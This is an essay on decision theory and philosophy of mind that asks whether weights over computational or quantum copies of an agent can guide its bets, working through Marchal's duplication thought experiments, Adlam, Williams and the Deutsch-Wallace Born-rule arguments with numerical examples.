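# Can a measure over computational copies of an agent guide its decisions?

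## What it would mean for a measure over copies to guide choice

Computational duplication is the copying of a program's state, or of a person's if a person is a kind of program, so that two or more continuations run from the same point. This happens routinely with ordinary software, but it becomes puzzling when the program is an agent that forms expectations, makes choices, and knows beforehand that it will be copied. Such an agent can ask which copy it should expect to be. Some philosophers and physicists answer with a measure, a set of non-negative weights over the copies, usually summing to one, meant to guide expectation or choice. Whether these weights should affect the agent's choices is a question for decision theory, and it is hard to make progress on it without specifying payoffs.

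Suppose an operator stops a program, copies its memory onto a second machine, and restarts one machine in a green room and the other in a blue room. The cameras stay off for the first minute, so neither copy knows the colour of its room during that time. The program knows this plan in advance. Each machine has its own bank account, and before the copying the operator offers the program a ticket for q dollars. If the program buys it, the operator takes q dollars from each account and then pays $1 into the green-room copy's account. The green account gains 1 − q dollars overall, and the blue one loses q. What should the program expect to see when the cameras come on, and how much should it pay for the ticket?

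A third-person description covers whatever an outside observer could record, which here means two machines, two rooms and two balances. It leaves nothing open. The program's own question, "will I see green?", is a first-person one, and the third-person description contains no answer to it, a predicament that Bruno Marchal calls first-person indeterminacy. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, describe nearly the same set-up with a human subject, Freya, whom a cloning device copies into a blue room and a green room. They argue that classical physics has no single random variable for the colour Freya will see. To define one, an outsider would have to be able to point to Freya after the copying, and there are two candidates. Any value of p between 0 and 1 for "Freya's private probability of seeing green" therefore fits everything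 that outside observers can measure. If they are right, no external experiment will ever pick out a measure, and its credentials have to come from somewhere else. (They also expect experiments of this kind on computer-simulated minds to become feasible far sooner than their quantum counterparts.)

In one of Derek Parfit's duplication cases, a machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars, leaving the original alive. If both people are identical with the earlier traveller, they must be identical with each other, which seems wrong once they lead separate lives. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity, and one person can be psychologically continuous with two successors. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, concludes from this that an agent about to divide should care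 about every successor as a future self. But she points out that Parfit's account does not directly settle how to weigh one successor's interests against another's. A measure over the successors might provide those weights.

After the copying, each copy is uncertain which copy it is. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Philosophers represent what the gods lack with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a position in it, such as a person, a place or a time. During the dark minute, the two copies of the program share one possible world and occupy different centres. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about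 which centre is one's own.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, separates pure cases of this uncertainty from superficial ones. In her example, one copy of a person has blue hair, the other has green hair, and neither has looked in a mirror. If a copy knows every third-person fact and can only ask "which one am I?", her uncertainty is pure. Now suppose that exactly one of the dyes stings, and a copy wakes with sore eyes but doesn't know which dye is responsible. Her uncertainty about her hair has become uncertainty about the world, because the blue dye stings in some possible worlds and the green dye stings in others. Chemistry could settle which dye stings, but nothing comparable could settle the pure case, since no physical process puts an "I" into one body or the other. Even the number of positions is open to dispute. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the question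 whether an AI and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical artificial environments, are two conscious beings or only one.

### Rules for choosing

The standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. An act leads to some consequence in each possible state of affairs, and its expected utility is

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × V(A(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the probability of s, and V(A(s)) is the value of what act A leads to in that state. Suppose the program treats "I wake in the green room" as a state with probability p and values only the money in its own account. Buying the ticket is then worth p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p − q. With p at one half the program should pay up to 50 cents, and with p at 0.8 it should pay up to 80. On the face of it the measure is guiding the choice.

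Decision theorists disagree, though, about which probabilities belong in the formula. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already acted, putting the $1,000,000 in the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent will take only that box and 0.25 if the agent will take both.

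Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights outcomes by their probability given the act. Taking one box is then worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000, so the evidential theorist takes one. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. The agent cannot now affect the contents, so if it assigns probability b to the box being full, taking one box is worth b × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of b, so the causal theorist takes both.

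An agent can also ask what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In Newcomb's problem, it would have wanted to commit to taking one box. For an agent with copies, this becomes policy choice, which means ranking rules by their total effect on the world when every copy follows the same one, and choosing the best. This approach suits programs well, because two copies that run the same code on the same inputs will do the same thing. Armstrong (2011) explains in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that a causal theorist ignores the matching decisions of the other copies, since one copy does not cause what another does, while an evidential theorist takes them into account.

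A bad set of weights can also expose an agent to exploitation. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. If the program put 0.6 on green and 0.6 on blue, it would pay 60 cents for each of two tickets that together bring every account exactly $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that betting odds that violate the axioms of probability always allow a Dutch book and, roughly speaking, odds that obey them never do. This rules out weights of 0.6 and 0.6, but it does not help anyone choose between weights of 0.5 each and weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

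Changing one's weights partway through is dangerous too. *Probability in two deterministic universes* (2018) observes that betting on the same situation at two different probabilities generally allows a Dutch book. Suppose the program uses 0.8 for green before the copying and 0.5 during the dark minute. It buys the green ticket for 75 cents, and each copy then sells its ticket back for 55. Both accounts are down 20 cents, whatever the colour of the walls. Greaves argues that a certain loss on every branch is just as bad as a loss whatever happens, because the agent has no future other than its successors on those branches.

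Suppose instead that the program sticks to 0.8 throughout and pays 75 cents. The green account gains 25 cents and the blue one loses 75, so together they are certain to lose 50 cents. This is a Dutch book if one owner holds both accounts, but not if each copy cares only about its own balance, because the green copy came out ahead. Armstrong objects that Dutch book arguments for particular self-locating credences rest on an unstated assumption about how much the copies value one another. It also matters what the bettor is maximising. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss decides whether an experimenter wakes the subject once or twice, and a drug removes her memory of the earlier waking. According to *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), a subject who maximises the growth rate of her wealth in this problem makes consistent bets before and after waking and escapes Dutch books.

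### Where the weights could enter

The weights could serve as the P of the formula, representing the agent's expectations before the copying. The philosopher Simon Saunders defended this for quantum measurements that split an observer in two. He reasoned that the observer should not expect oblivion and cannot anticipate seeing two incompatible results at once, so she must expect one or the other without knowing which. Greaves disagrees. She says that uncertainty requires ignorance of some fact, and that this observer knows she will see each result, through different successors. I find no missing fact in the two-room case either. The idea still has defenders. According to Algorithmic Idealism, a view discussed in *Realism about the external world* (2026), an agent who faces repeated duplication has a "private objective chance" of ending up as each of the final agents.

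The weights could instead be credences that the copies hold during the dark minute. Greaves accepts that the uncertainty is real at this stage, since each copy is one of the two and does not know which. There is further dispute about what those credences should be. The best-known proposal is the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to subjectively identical positions in one world. An agent that must choose before the copying also needs some way to apply these later credences to its earlier choice. Greaves considers an argument that the agent should adopt in advance the strategy its successors would rationally follow, given that it learns nothing relevant in between. She thinks the argument works but obscures the real reason for the choice.

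For her, that reason lies in what the agent cares about. A caring measure is a measure of how much the agent cares about each successor. It replaces P in the formula, while V still scores the consequences, so the weights express concern rather than likelihood. Since the agent knows the whole outcome in advance, one can also read the weighted sum as its utility for that outcome, with the weights as part of its goals. In her example, the agent must decide whether to sign a form. If it signs, one successor gets chocolate and the other has to eat olives, which the agent hates; if it doesn't sign, neither successor eats. If chocolate is worth 1, hunger 0 and olives −1, and the chocolate successor has a weight of w, then signing is worth w − (1 − w), so the agent should sign if w is above one half. Nothing in this calculation is uncertain. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), which treats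 subjective uncertainty and caring as the two main proposals for quantum branching, finds her criticisms of the uncertainty view fairly persuasive.

These readings can be impossible to distinguish by an agent's behaviour. An agent that cares about the green copy to degree w values the ticket at w(1 − q) − (1 − w)q = w − q, which is the earlier formula with a different letter.

### The test of idleness

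To test whether a measure guides choice, we can hold the agent's goals, beliefs and decision rule fixed, change only the measure, and see whether any choice changes. If none does, the measure does not guide choice. The goals include how much the agent values what happens to each successor. The beliefs include everything that could go into a third-person description of the world, including ordinary chances. The decision rule must stay fixed because changing it can hide the effect of changing the measure. Armstrong notes that evidential and causal theorists who use different rules for self-locating credence can generally reach the same decisions.

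Suppose the ticket costs 60 cents and the program's goal is to maximize the total in the two accounts. Buying brings in $1 and costs $1.20 in total, so a program that ranks policies by their total effect refuses, whether the measure on green is 0.5 or 0.8. The measure doesn't affect the decision. Equal weights always give the right verdict here, because weighting each account by one half just divides the total by two. In this case they give $0.50 − $0.60 = −$0.10, which is half the total loss of $0.20. Such a measure is harmless but redundant, since the program could delete it without changing any bet.

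Now suppose the program puts 0.8 on green and buys. It has knowingly given up 20 cents of the total, so maximising the total cannot have been its goal. It is behaving like an agent that values a dollar in the green account four times as much as a dollar in the blue one. In Adlam's general version, if the goal is to maximise a weighted sum of the copies' winnings, the credences that best serve it are the weights divided by their sum. These credences can be calculated from the goal alone, whereas a gambler who wants as much money as possible still has to find out how a loaded die falls. On Adlam's account, the program's 0.8 is therefore a preference, and once that preference is written into the goal, as the test requires, the measure gives no further guidance.

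A defender of the measure can reply that the program may be selfish, caring only about what it ends up with, and may think it has an 80 per cent chance of being the green copy. The measure then changes the program's bet but not its goal. I think this reply succeeds only if "what I end up with" refers to something definite before the measure is applied, and the two candidates cast doubt on that.

Some decision rules do need a measure, as a second bet shows. In this bet, the program's only goal is to increase the balance of one charitable fund, so no copy's private interests are at stake. During the dark minute, each copy may press a button. Pressing it in the green room adds $3 to the fund, and pressing it in the blue room removes $2. The copies run the same code, so either both press or neither does. The table gives the value of pressing, compared with not pressing, for two credences in being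 the green copy.

| Decision rule | Credence 0.5 | Credence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy choice | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| EDT | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| CDT | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |

Policy choice adds the effects of both presses, which total one dollar, and doesn't use the credence. EDT gives the same value, because a copy that presses can be sure the other one does too. A copy that follows CDT counts only the effect of its own press. If p is its credence in being the green copy, that press is worth 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, so it presses if p is above 0.4 and holds back if p is below. The goal and the beliefs about the world are the same in both columns, so under CDT the measure passes the test.

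With a credence of 0.2, the causal theorist forgoes a dollar that it would have committed to collecting if asked beforehand. With equal credences, it makes the choice it would have committed to. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there are self-locating beliefs that make the best advance policy acceptable to a causal theorist. They also describe problems in which the environment's dependence on the agent's policy changes abruptly, and no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always supplies such beliefs. A supporter of CDT can treat the credence as one more belief that a rational agent must have. A supporter of policy choice will answer that choosing by policy gains the fund its dollar without that credence.

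## The Washington and Moscow duplication

Marchal's *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004) describes an earlier case similar to that of the two rooms. A machine copies a traveller from Brussels into Washington and Moscow, and Marchal gives each city a probability of one half. He then extends the same reasoning to argue that physics itself is a measure over computations.

Marchal assumes, without trying to prove it, a hypothesis he calls comp, short for computationalism. Its central claim is that, at some level of description, a doctor could replace your brain with a digital device and you would survive without noticing any change. He calls this the substitution level and argues that nobody can know for certain where it lies. He adds Church's thesis, which implies that all universal digital machines can imitate one another, and arithmetical realism, the view that statements about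 numbers are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks.

If a digital brain would preserve you, travelling as digital data should too. A machine in Brussels scans the traveller and destroys his body, and a machine in Helsinki rebuilds him from the data. He carries a diary, which is destroyed and rebuilt with him, and an observer who stays outside the machines keeps another. Marchal defines the first-person point of view as the contents of the traveller's diary, and the third-person point of view as the contents of the observer's. On a simple trip the diaries agree. If the technicians in Helsinki hold the data for a year before rebuilding him, only the observer's diary mentions the delay, because a traveller in a windowless box cannot notice it.

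Now the Brussels machine sends the data to both Washington and Moscow, and he is rebuilt in each city. Before he leaves, he has no argument, for either city, that he will fail to survive there. If a friend asks where to telephone him afterwards, he can correctly answer "both". But neither copy will write in his diary "I feel myself to be in both cities". If he writes "I will see Washington" before he leaves, the man in Moscow will find a mistake in his diary, and if he writes "I will see Moscow", the man in Washington will. From this original example of first-person indeterminacy, Marchal concludes that the traveller cannot predict his own experience with certainty, although an outside observer can predict everything that happens.

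The figure of one half comes from symmetry. Swapping the two cities would make no difference that the traveller could notice, so Marchal finds it reasonable to give them equal probabilities. He says he uses probability mainly to simplify the presentation, and that some other measure of credibility might serve at this stage. This caution is justified, because symmetry can show that two weights are equal without showing that they are probabilities. Equal weights can also be shares, as when a mother leaves half her estate to each of two sons.

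### Delays, originals and simulations

Marchal next argues that delaying one of the reconstructions doesn't change the odds. In this version, the traveller is rebuilt in Washington at once and in Moscow a year later. Neither successor can feel a delay, so whatever odds applied to the original journey also apply to this one.

Suppose instead that the Brussels machine scans the traveller, sends the data to Amsterdam, and leaves him where he was. Marchal treats this as a duplication from Brussels to Brussels and Amsterdam, with no delay in Brussels, so the traveller should again assign Amsterdam a probability of one half. He admits that this is counterintuitive, since the machine in Brussels has only taken a very detailed picture, and people are not usually afraid of pictures of themselves. But if the traveller felt certain of staying in Brussels, his successor in Amsterdam would know that the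 certainty was misplaced, even if he could never convince the man in Brussels. The result conflicts with Robert Nozick's theory that a person survives as his closest continuer, if "closest" means closest in space and time.

Finally, a computer can simulate Washington and Moscow. If the simulation is detailed enough, the traveller cannot tell the simulated city from the real one for a limited time, and Marchal leaves the odds unchanged.

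These arguments share the premise that the traveller's odds cannot depend on a feature of the process that he cannot perceive. This goes beyond assuming that he survives, and it does not settle how much he should care about each successor. He might care less about one who wakes in a thousand years, or one who will live for ten minutes before an operator switches off the simulation. Marchal could answer that these are differences in value and do not affect the odds. But as with the green-room ticket, the traveller's bets would not show whether he cared less about a successor or assigned that outcome lower odds.

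### From duplication to physics

The universal dovetailer is a program that runs all programs. It runs a few steps of one, then a few of another, and keeps coming back to each, so that every step of every program eventually runs. If it ran them one after another, it would get stuck on the first program that never stops. It cannot simply leave such programs out. Suppose a programming language could express every computable function that always returns an answer, and no others. List its programs as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and define g(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1. This function always returns an answer, so some program Pₖ on the list must compute it. But then Pₖ(k) = Pₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible. Any language that can express all these functions therefore also includes programs that run for ever, and no mechanical test can separate the two kinds in advance.

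*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) explains that Marchal calls a physical universe "robust" if it is large and long-lived enough to run the dovetailer forever. Suppose you are about to drop a pen in such a universe. The dovetailer will reach the present state of your brain infinitely often, in every kind of simulated surroundings, and each time it will compute something that happens next. By the earlier steps of the argument, it does not matter that these continuations are simulated or that some of them come very late. You are in the same position as the traveller in Brussels, with these continuations in place of Washington and Moscow. To predict what you will see when you let go of the pen, you need a measure over all these continuations, and Marchal concludes that physics is that measure.

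Marchal's last step is meant to answer the objection that the universe is too small to run the dovetailer. He argues, as Tim Maudlin did independently, that an engineer could reduce the physical activity behind an experience as far as she liked without changing the computation. If so, experience belongs to the computation and not to the matter. Under arithmetical realism the computations already exist, so no physical machine has to run them. This step is much more contestable than the duplication, and a reader can accept the whole Washington and Moscow argument without it.

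The argument predicts that the laws of physics follow from the theory of computation. If the derived laws differed from those physicists observe, comp would be false. However, in an earlier version of the argument, *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, Marchal (2000) concedes that he has shown only that physics must come from such a measure. He has not shown what exactly the measure ranges over or how to compute it.

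In an example from the same text, a computer rebuilds the traveller in ten simulated environments, one of Washington and nine identical ones of Moscow. Counting every copy gives Moscow a probability of nine in ten. But no successor could tell one of the nine from another, and Marchal's premise about imperceptible differences suggests counting them as one, which reduces the probability to a half. Suppose this second way of counting is applied generally. A brain with n on-off inputs has 2ⁿ possible next inputs, and if each counts once, they are all equally likely. People should then expect random static from their senses at every moment. Marchal says that since they do not see static, either comp or this way of counting is false.

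His remedy is to put the weights on whole computational histories instead of momentary states. Histories that stop are countable, so he discards them as negligible beside the uncountably many that go on for ever. The measure must also give very little weight to "white rabbits", the histories in which orderly experience suddenly turns absurd. Marchal wrote down the outline of a formula for the weights, left its central operation undefined, and said that he had never been able to define it. (*Law without law* (2017) begins from a different, algorithmic measure.)

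By 2004 Marchal had turned to logic. He considers an idealised machine that reasons correctly about arithmetic, and reads "p has probability one" as "the machine proves p, and p is consistent with what it proves". For statements that the dovetailer can verify, the resulting logic contains the principle that if p is true, then it is certain that p is possible. In 1974 Robert Goldblatt had shown how to translate a minimal form of quantum logic, the logic of yes-or-no measurements on quantum systems, into a modal logic with the same principle. The resemblance is interesting, but Marchal's logic concerns which propositions are certain and assigns no intermediate probabilities, so nobody could use it to price a ticket. Marchal leaves open whether his logics violate Bell's inequality, a limit on correlations that quantum systems are known to break.

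The dispute over how much this achieves continued on an internet mailing list, in a discussion that Resch opened in 2019 called *Sean Carroll gets past "Step 3" of the UDA*. Brent Meeker called the derivation of physics "hand waving aspiration". Marchal replied that he already had the full quantum logic, with testable differences from the physicists' versions, and an account of consciousness. Even by his own description, he has a logic and still lacks the numerical measure.

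### Counting the diaries

Marchal has two further supports for the figure of one half, frequencies and bets. For the frequencies, let the traveller repeat the trip. Both successors return to Brussels and go through the machine again, then all four do, and so on. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ diaries, and every possible sequence of Washingtons and Moscows appears in exactly one of them. The number of diaries that record Washington exactly k times is

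n! / (k!(n − k)!).

After ten rounds there are 1,024 diaries, and 672 of them, about 66 per cent, record between four and six Washingtons. After 100 rounds, more than 96 per cent record between 40 and 60. After n rounds, the share of diaries whose frequency of Washington differs from one half by more than ε is at most 1/(4nε²), which approaches zero as n grows.

Resch describes a software version of the same experiment. A conscious program watches a ball while the process that runs it forks eight times, and after each fork the ball turns red in one copy and blue in the other. Of the 256 final copies, only two have seen a single colour throughout, and most have seen what looks like a series of coin tosses. In a second test, the process does not fork, and a random number generator picks the colours. Resch asks whether the program could tell which test came first, and even John Clark, Marchal's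 most persistent critic on the list, agrees that it could not.

Nearly all the diaries show frequencies near a half, but this supports a probability of a half only for someone who already gives each diary the same weight, because only then does "nearly all the diaries" support "probably mine". Suppose the traveller instead gives Washington 0.8 in every round. A diary with k Washingtons in n rounds then has weight 0.8ᵏ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. After 100 rounds, only about four diaries in 100,000 record 70 or more Washingtons, but together they have over 99 per cent of the weight. This traveller should therefore also expect frequencies that match his measure. The law of large numbers applies equally to any weights he starts with, and the set of diaries is the same in every case. This is what we would expect if Jones and Müller are right that any private probability fits the outside facts.

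A traveller who forgot how the machine worked and estimated the chance of seeing Washington from his own diary would usually arrive at about a half, where "usually" again means "in most diaries". One successor would have seen only Washington and would be very confident of seeing it again.

### A bet placed in Brussels

Before the copying, a bookmaker in Brussels offers the traveller a choice of tickets. Each ticket specifies how much the successor in each city will receive or pay.

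| Option | In Washington | In Moscow | Expected value at ½ each | Sum for both successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington ticket | +$10 | −$4 | +$3 | +$6 |
| Moscow ticket | −$4 | +$10 | +$3 | +$6 |
| Split ticket | +$4 | +$4 | +$4 | +$8 |
| No ticket | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A traveller who gives each city a probability of one half buys the split ticket. So does one who has no view about where he will find himself and adds up what his successors win. The two make the same choice whatever the prizes, because equal weights only divide the total by the number of successors, as they did with the two bank accounts. They still agree even if an extra dollar is worth less to a rich successor than to a poor one, as long as both convert each successor's winnings into value before adding.

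The number of copies has to be the same for every option. If one option produces two copies with $3 each and another produces three with $2.50 each, the first has the higher average and the second has the higher total.

A traveller who wants his two successors to do as well as possible between them can therefore buy the same ticket without using a probability of one half. A weight of 0.8 on Washington would change his choice, since the Washington ticket would then be worth $7.20 and the split ticket still $4. Adlam would describe that weighting as a preference for the Washington successor.

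Marchal's ten simulations are only an apparent exception. Suppose a ticket costs each successor 70 cents, to be spent or saved inside his simulation, and pays $1 to anyone in Moscow. Adding up the results for all ten gives 9 × $0.30 − $0.70 = $2.00, so the traveller buys. If the nine identical Moscow simulations count as one and Moscow has a probability of one half, the ticket is worth ½ × $0.30 − ½ × $0.70 = −$0.20, so he refuses. The two methods give different answers, even though the number of copies is fixed, because they assume different numbers of people in Moscow who stand to gain. If the nine identical simulations contain only one beneficiary, the sum is $0.30 − $0.70 = −$0.40, and the traveller refuses under the first method too. Once his goals specify whose gains count and how often, he can decide without the probability.

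### Bets between people copied together

A lone traveller has nobody in his situation to bet against, so Marchal suggests copying whole groups. One copy of the group arrives in Washington and another in Moscow. The members can therefore bet with one another beforehand, settle up afterwards, and judge whether the odds were fair. He calls this the first-person plural point of view. To the members of each group, the indeterminacy looks like an ordinary chance event that they can all observe.

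The bets can be settled, but it is less clear whether settling them reveals the fair odds. Suppose Ann and Bob go through the machine together. Ann gives Washington a weight of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.5. They agree that Bob will pay Ann $1 if they find themselves in Washington and that she will pay him $3 if they find themselves in Moscow. Ann values the bet at 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20, and Bob values it at 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1.00, so both are happy to accept. Ann gains $1 in Washington and Bob gains $3 in Moscow, and both outcomes are consistent with both sets of weights.

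Repetition doesn't settle the dispute either. After 100 rounds, Ann is ahead only in the lines of succession that include more than 75 Washingtons, which are about one in eleven million of all lines. Bob will say she has been betting foolishly. Ann can reply that those lines carry about 87 per cent of the weight by the measure she has used all along.

A banker who guaranteed the debts of all Ann's successors would be right to side with Bob, because in each round the two Anns who come out of a given machine lose $2 between them. But like a single owner of the green and blue accounts, he can add up the amounts without a measure. Marchal's group bets therefore presuppose a measure when the bettors keep their own winnings, but not when somebody pools them. The groups do show that the indeterminacy need not be private, since several people can share it and agree on how each round came out.

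### Who is "you"?

Clark thinks the question itself is flawed. Once a machine has duplicated you, "you" could mean either copy, so there is no single city that you will see. In Resch's discussion, Clark contrasts this with radioactive decay. Nobody can say today whether a particular uranium atom will decay tomorrow, but we can know by the day after. He argues that we will never learn which city was the right answer for the traveller, because there was no right answer. He also denies that two minds exist until the copies notice a difference. In his view, seeing Washington turns the man who left into the Washington man, so "because you saw Washington" fully answers the question "Why am I the Washington man?"

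Marchal replies that Clark keeps ignoring the distinction between the first-person and third-person points of view. He says the question is about what the diary will record, and each diary will name one city. He asks the traveller to find a prediction that both successors will confirm. Neither will confirm "I will die" or "I will see both at once", and only one will confirm each of "Washington" and "Moscow". Both will confirm "I will see one of the two, and I cannot say which".

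Marchal also notes that Clark accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch and observers divide along with everything else. That interpretation seems to rely on the same indeterminacy. Clark answers that after a quantum split it is obvious whom the question was for and what the right answer would have been, and that nobody stands outside the universe to see both results. This difference is not convincing, because the man in Moscow can also look out of the window and check yesterday's prediction. He can telephone his double, which nobody can do across quantum branches, but it is hard to see why the ability to communicate should make an otherwise meaningful question meaningless.

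So Marchal's reply has some force against the charge of gibberish, but it gives less support to the measure. The prediction that both diaries confirm contains no number, and if the traveller added "with probability one half", neither diary could confirm or refute the addition. Clark's objection does not apply to the bookmaker's offer, because "The man in Washington gets $10 and the man in Moscow pays $4" contains no ambiguous pronoun. A traveller who adds up his successors' winnings can act on the offer without deciding which of them is "you".

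### Settling the question arbitrarily

The traveller might accept that no fact determines which successor he will be, and still want to act out of self-interest. He would then need a way of choosing when the relevant question has no determinate answer. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, offers one, although his main example involves a single survivor. A man called Alpha enters a machine and a man called Omega comes out, so altered that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that he is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. He can spend $100 on a party beforehand, or invest it and make Omega rich. Williams assigns these values:

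| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If an ordinary lottery gave Alpha an even chance of survival, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he should invest. In the indeterminate case, Williams replaces the average with a rule called Caprice. He calls each acceptable way of settling the question a sharpening, and Caprice permits any act that is best on at least one sharpening. Alpha may therefore either invest or refuse.

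Caprice uses no weights. Williams prefers to add a second rule, Randomize, under which Alpha picks arbitrarily, choosing each act with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it. These shares are a kind of weight, and if there are infinitely many sharpenings, Williams needs a measure to define them. The shares determine how often people in Alpha's position would invest, but they are never multiplied by payoffs.

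If Alpha chose arbitrarily between the sharpenings at each decision, he could lose money needlessly. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. Compared with keeping the investment, cancelling is worth −95 if he is Omega and +5 if he is not, so it is the better choice on the second sharpening. But investing and then cancelling leaves him 5 units worse off than refusing at the start, whether or not he is Omega. With an independent fifty-fifty pick each time, he would do this in a quarter of cases. Williams therefore has each choice rule out the sharpenings on which it would have been wrong. Once Alpha has invested, he must act as though he will be Omega, so he turns down the refund.

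Adam Elga found a harder problem. The broker offers Alpha one extra unit to wait five minutes before deciding. Alpha knows that he will then choose at random, so waiting is worth +56 if he is Omega and −94 if he is not. Investing at once is better on the first sharpening and refusing at once is better on the second, so waiting is not the best option on either, even though the extra unit looks like a free gain. Williams considers several repairs. In the boldest, an arbitrary choice really is a way of making up one's mind about who one will be, and each sharpening includes the assumption that Alpha will later choose rationally by its standard. Waiting is then the best option on both sharpenings, worth +101 on the first and −89 on the second.

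Williams does not apply the theory to the tickets in Brussels, but if we do, we get the odd result that the traveller is not permitted to buy the split ticket, which wins both on equal probabilities and on the sum. The split ticket is not best on either sharpening, because the Washington ticket is best if he will be the Washington successor and the Moscow ticket is best if he will be the Moscow successor. Williams accepts verdicts of this kind. He says that if it is indeterminate whether a patient is still alive, a doctor may give the expensive treatment or none, but not a cheap and mediocre one as a compromise.

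The theory is still useful here because it describes an agent who faces indeterminate survival and avoids the broker's trap without ever averaging over the possibilities. If such an agent is rational, a self-interested traveller does not need a measure just to choose consistently. But the theory fits duplication badly. The man in Moscow learns that the Washington ticket was the wrong choice as soon as he reads a street sign and remembers buying it, whereas Omega never learns anything that shows Alpha chose wrongly. Williams also assumes that identity is what matters in survival. A traveller who rejects this, as Parfit does, and cares about both successors has no question about himself to settle and can buy the split ticket.

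## Deriving weights for quantum branches from rational choice

Marchal had only symmetry as a basis for weighing Washington against Moscow. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, an observer's successors have weights that physicists already use. Several authors have tried to prove that a rational agent must bet according to those weights. If they are right, a similar proof might work for copies of a program.

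Quantum mechanics describes a system by a state, and states can be added together. A cat in a sealed box can be in the state α|alive⟩ + β|dead⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, works out what happens when somebody looks. A person who looks at a live cat ends up seeing a live cat, and a person who looks at a dead cat ends up seeing a dead one. The equations act on each part of a sum separately, so looking at the combined state produces

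α|alive, sees alive⟩ + β|dead, sees dead⟩.

There are now two observers, one who sees a live cat and one who sees a dead cat. The surroundings carry so many traces of each result that the two parts of the quantum state no longer interfere with each other. This process is called decoherence, and the separate parts are called branches. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the squared size of its amplitude, so it is |α|² for a live cat and |β|² for a dead one. Experiments have confirmed predictions that rest on this rule, some of them to 13 decimal places (Adlam and Barandes, 2026, *Against Many Worlds*). But if both results occur, it is unclear what these numbers are probabilities of. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch suggested asking instead how a rational agent would bet before the measurement.

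### Two equal branches

Wallace (2005) reduces the argument to its essentials in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper he keeps online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it. Suppose a particle is about to decay on one branch and survive on another. Alice can take bet A, which pays $1,000 if the particle decays, or bet B, which pays $1,000 if it survives. Right after the payment, a machine erases every trace of what the particle did and which bet she took. Either bet then leaves one Alice with $1,000 and another with nothing. If the two branches have equal weights, the bets lead to physically identical futures.

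The argument assumes Preparation Indifference, the axiom that Alice does not care which of two futures she gets if they are physically identical from some moment before she can spend the money. She must therefore value the two bets equally, which amounts to giving each branch a probability of one half. We can then leave out the erasing machine, because neither later Alice cares about the facts it erased. The same reasoning applies to any number of equal branches.

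Symmetry arguments are weaker for ordinary dice than for quantum branches. A die's six faces are alike, but it lands on only one of them, so something must have broken the symmetry. Wallace observes that nothing breaks it when every result occurs. Adlam and Barandes conclude from the same fact that symmetry can't support a probability in many worlds. On their view only the symmetries of a selection process can do that, and many worlds has no such process. They give the example of a dartboard, which looks the same however you rotate it. You can't infer from this where a dart will land unless you know something about how people throw. Their argument is a serious objection to treating the weights as Alice's chances of ending up on each branch. It is a weaker objection to the betting argument, in which Alice only has to choose between two futures that turn out to be the same.

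### Dividing the heavier branch

Now suppose that Alice measures a particle whose spin will be "down" on a branch of weight 1/3 and "up" on a branch of weight 2/3. A ticket pays $30 to each successor who sees up and takes $45 from each who sees down. Before deciding, she imagines a second particle that splits the up branch into two equal parts, "left" and "right". Amplitudes multiply, and √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3), so the state becomes

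√(1/3)|down⟩ + √(1/3)|up, left⟩ + √(1/3)|up, right⟩.

These three branches have equal weights, so by the previous argument each has probability 1/3. Two of them are up branches, so up has probability 2/3 and the ticket is worth ($30 + $30 − $45)/3 = $5. More generally, if up has weight m/n, Alice can divide the state into n branches of equal weight, m of them up, so up has probability m/n. A further step extends this result to irrational weights.

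But the original measurement had no second particle, so the answer applies to it only if Alice doesn't care whether the up branch divides. In Deutsch's proof, this indifference comes from an assumption that Wallace later named Measurement Neutrality, under which a rational agent is indifferent between two ways of measuring the same quantity on the same state for the same payoffs. Wallace's 2005 version uses an axiom called Constancy, which amounts to indifference to branching when branching changes nobody's reward. The ticket example shows how much the argument depends on this indifference.

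| How Alice values the ticket | Up branch left whole | Up branch divided |
|---|---|---|
| Born weights | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| Equal weight for each successor | −$7.50 | +$5.00 |
| Sum over all successors | −$15.00 | +$15.00 |

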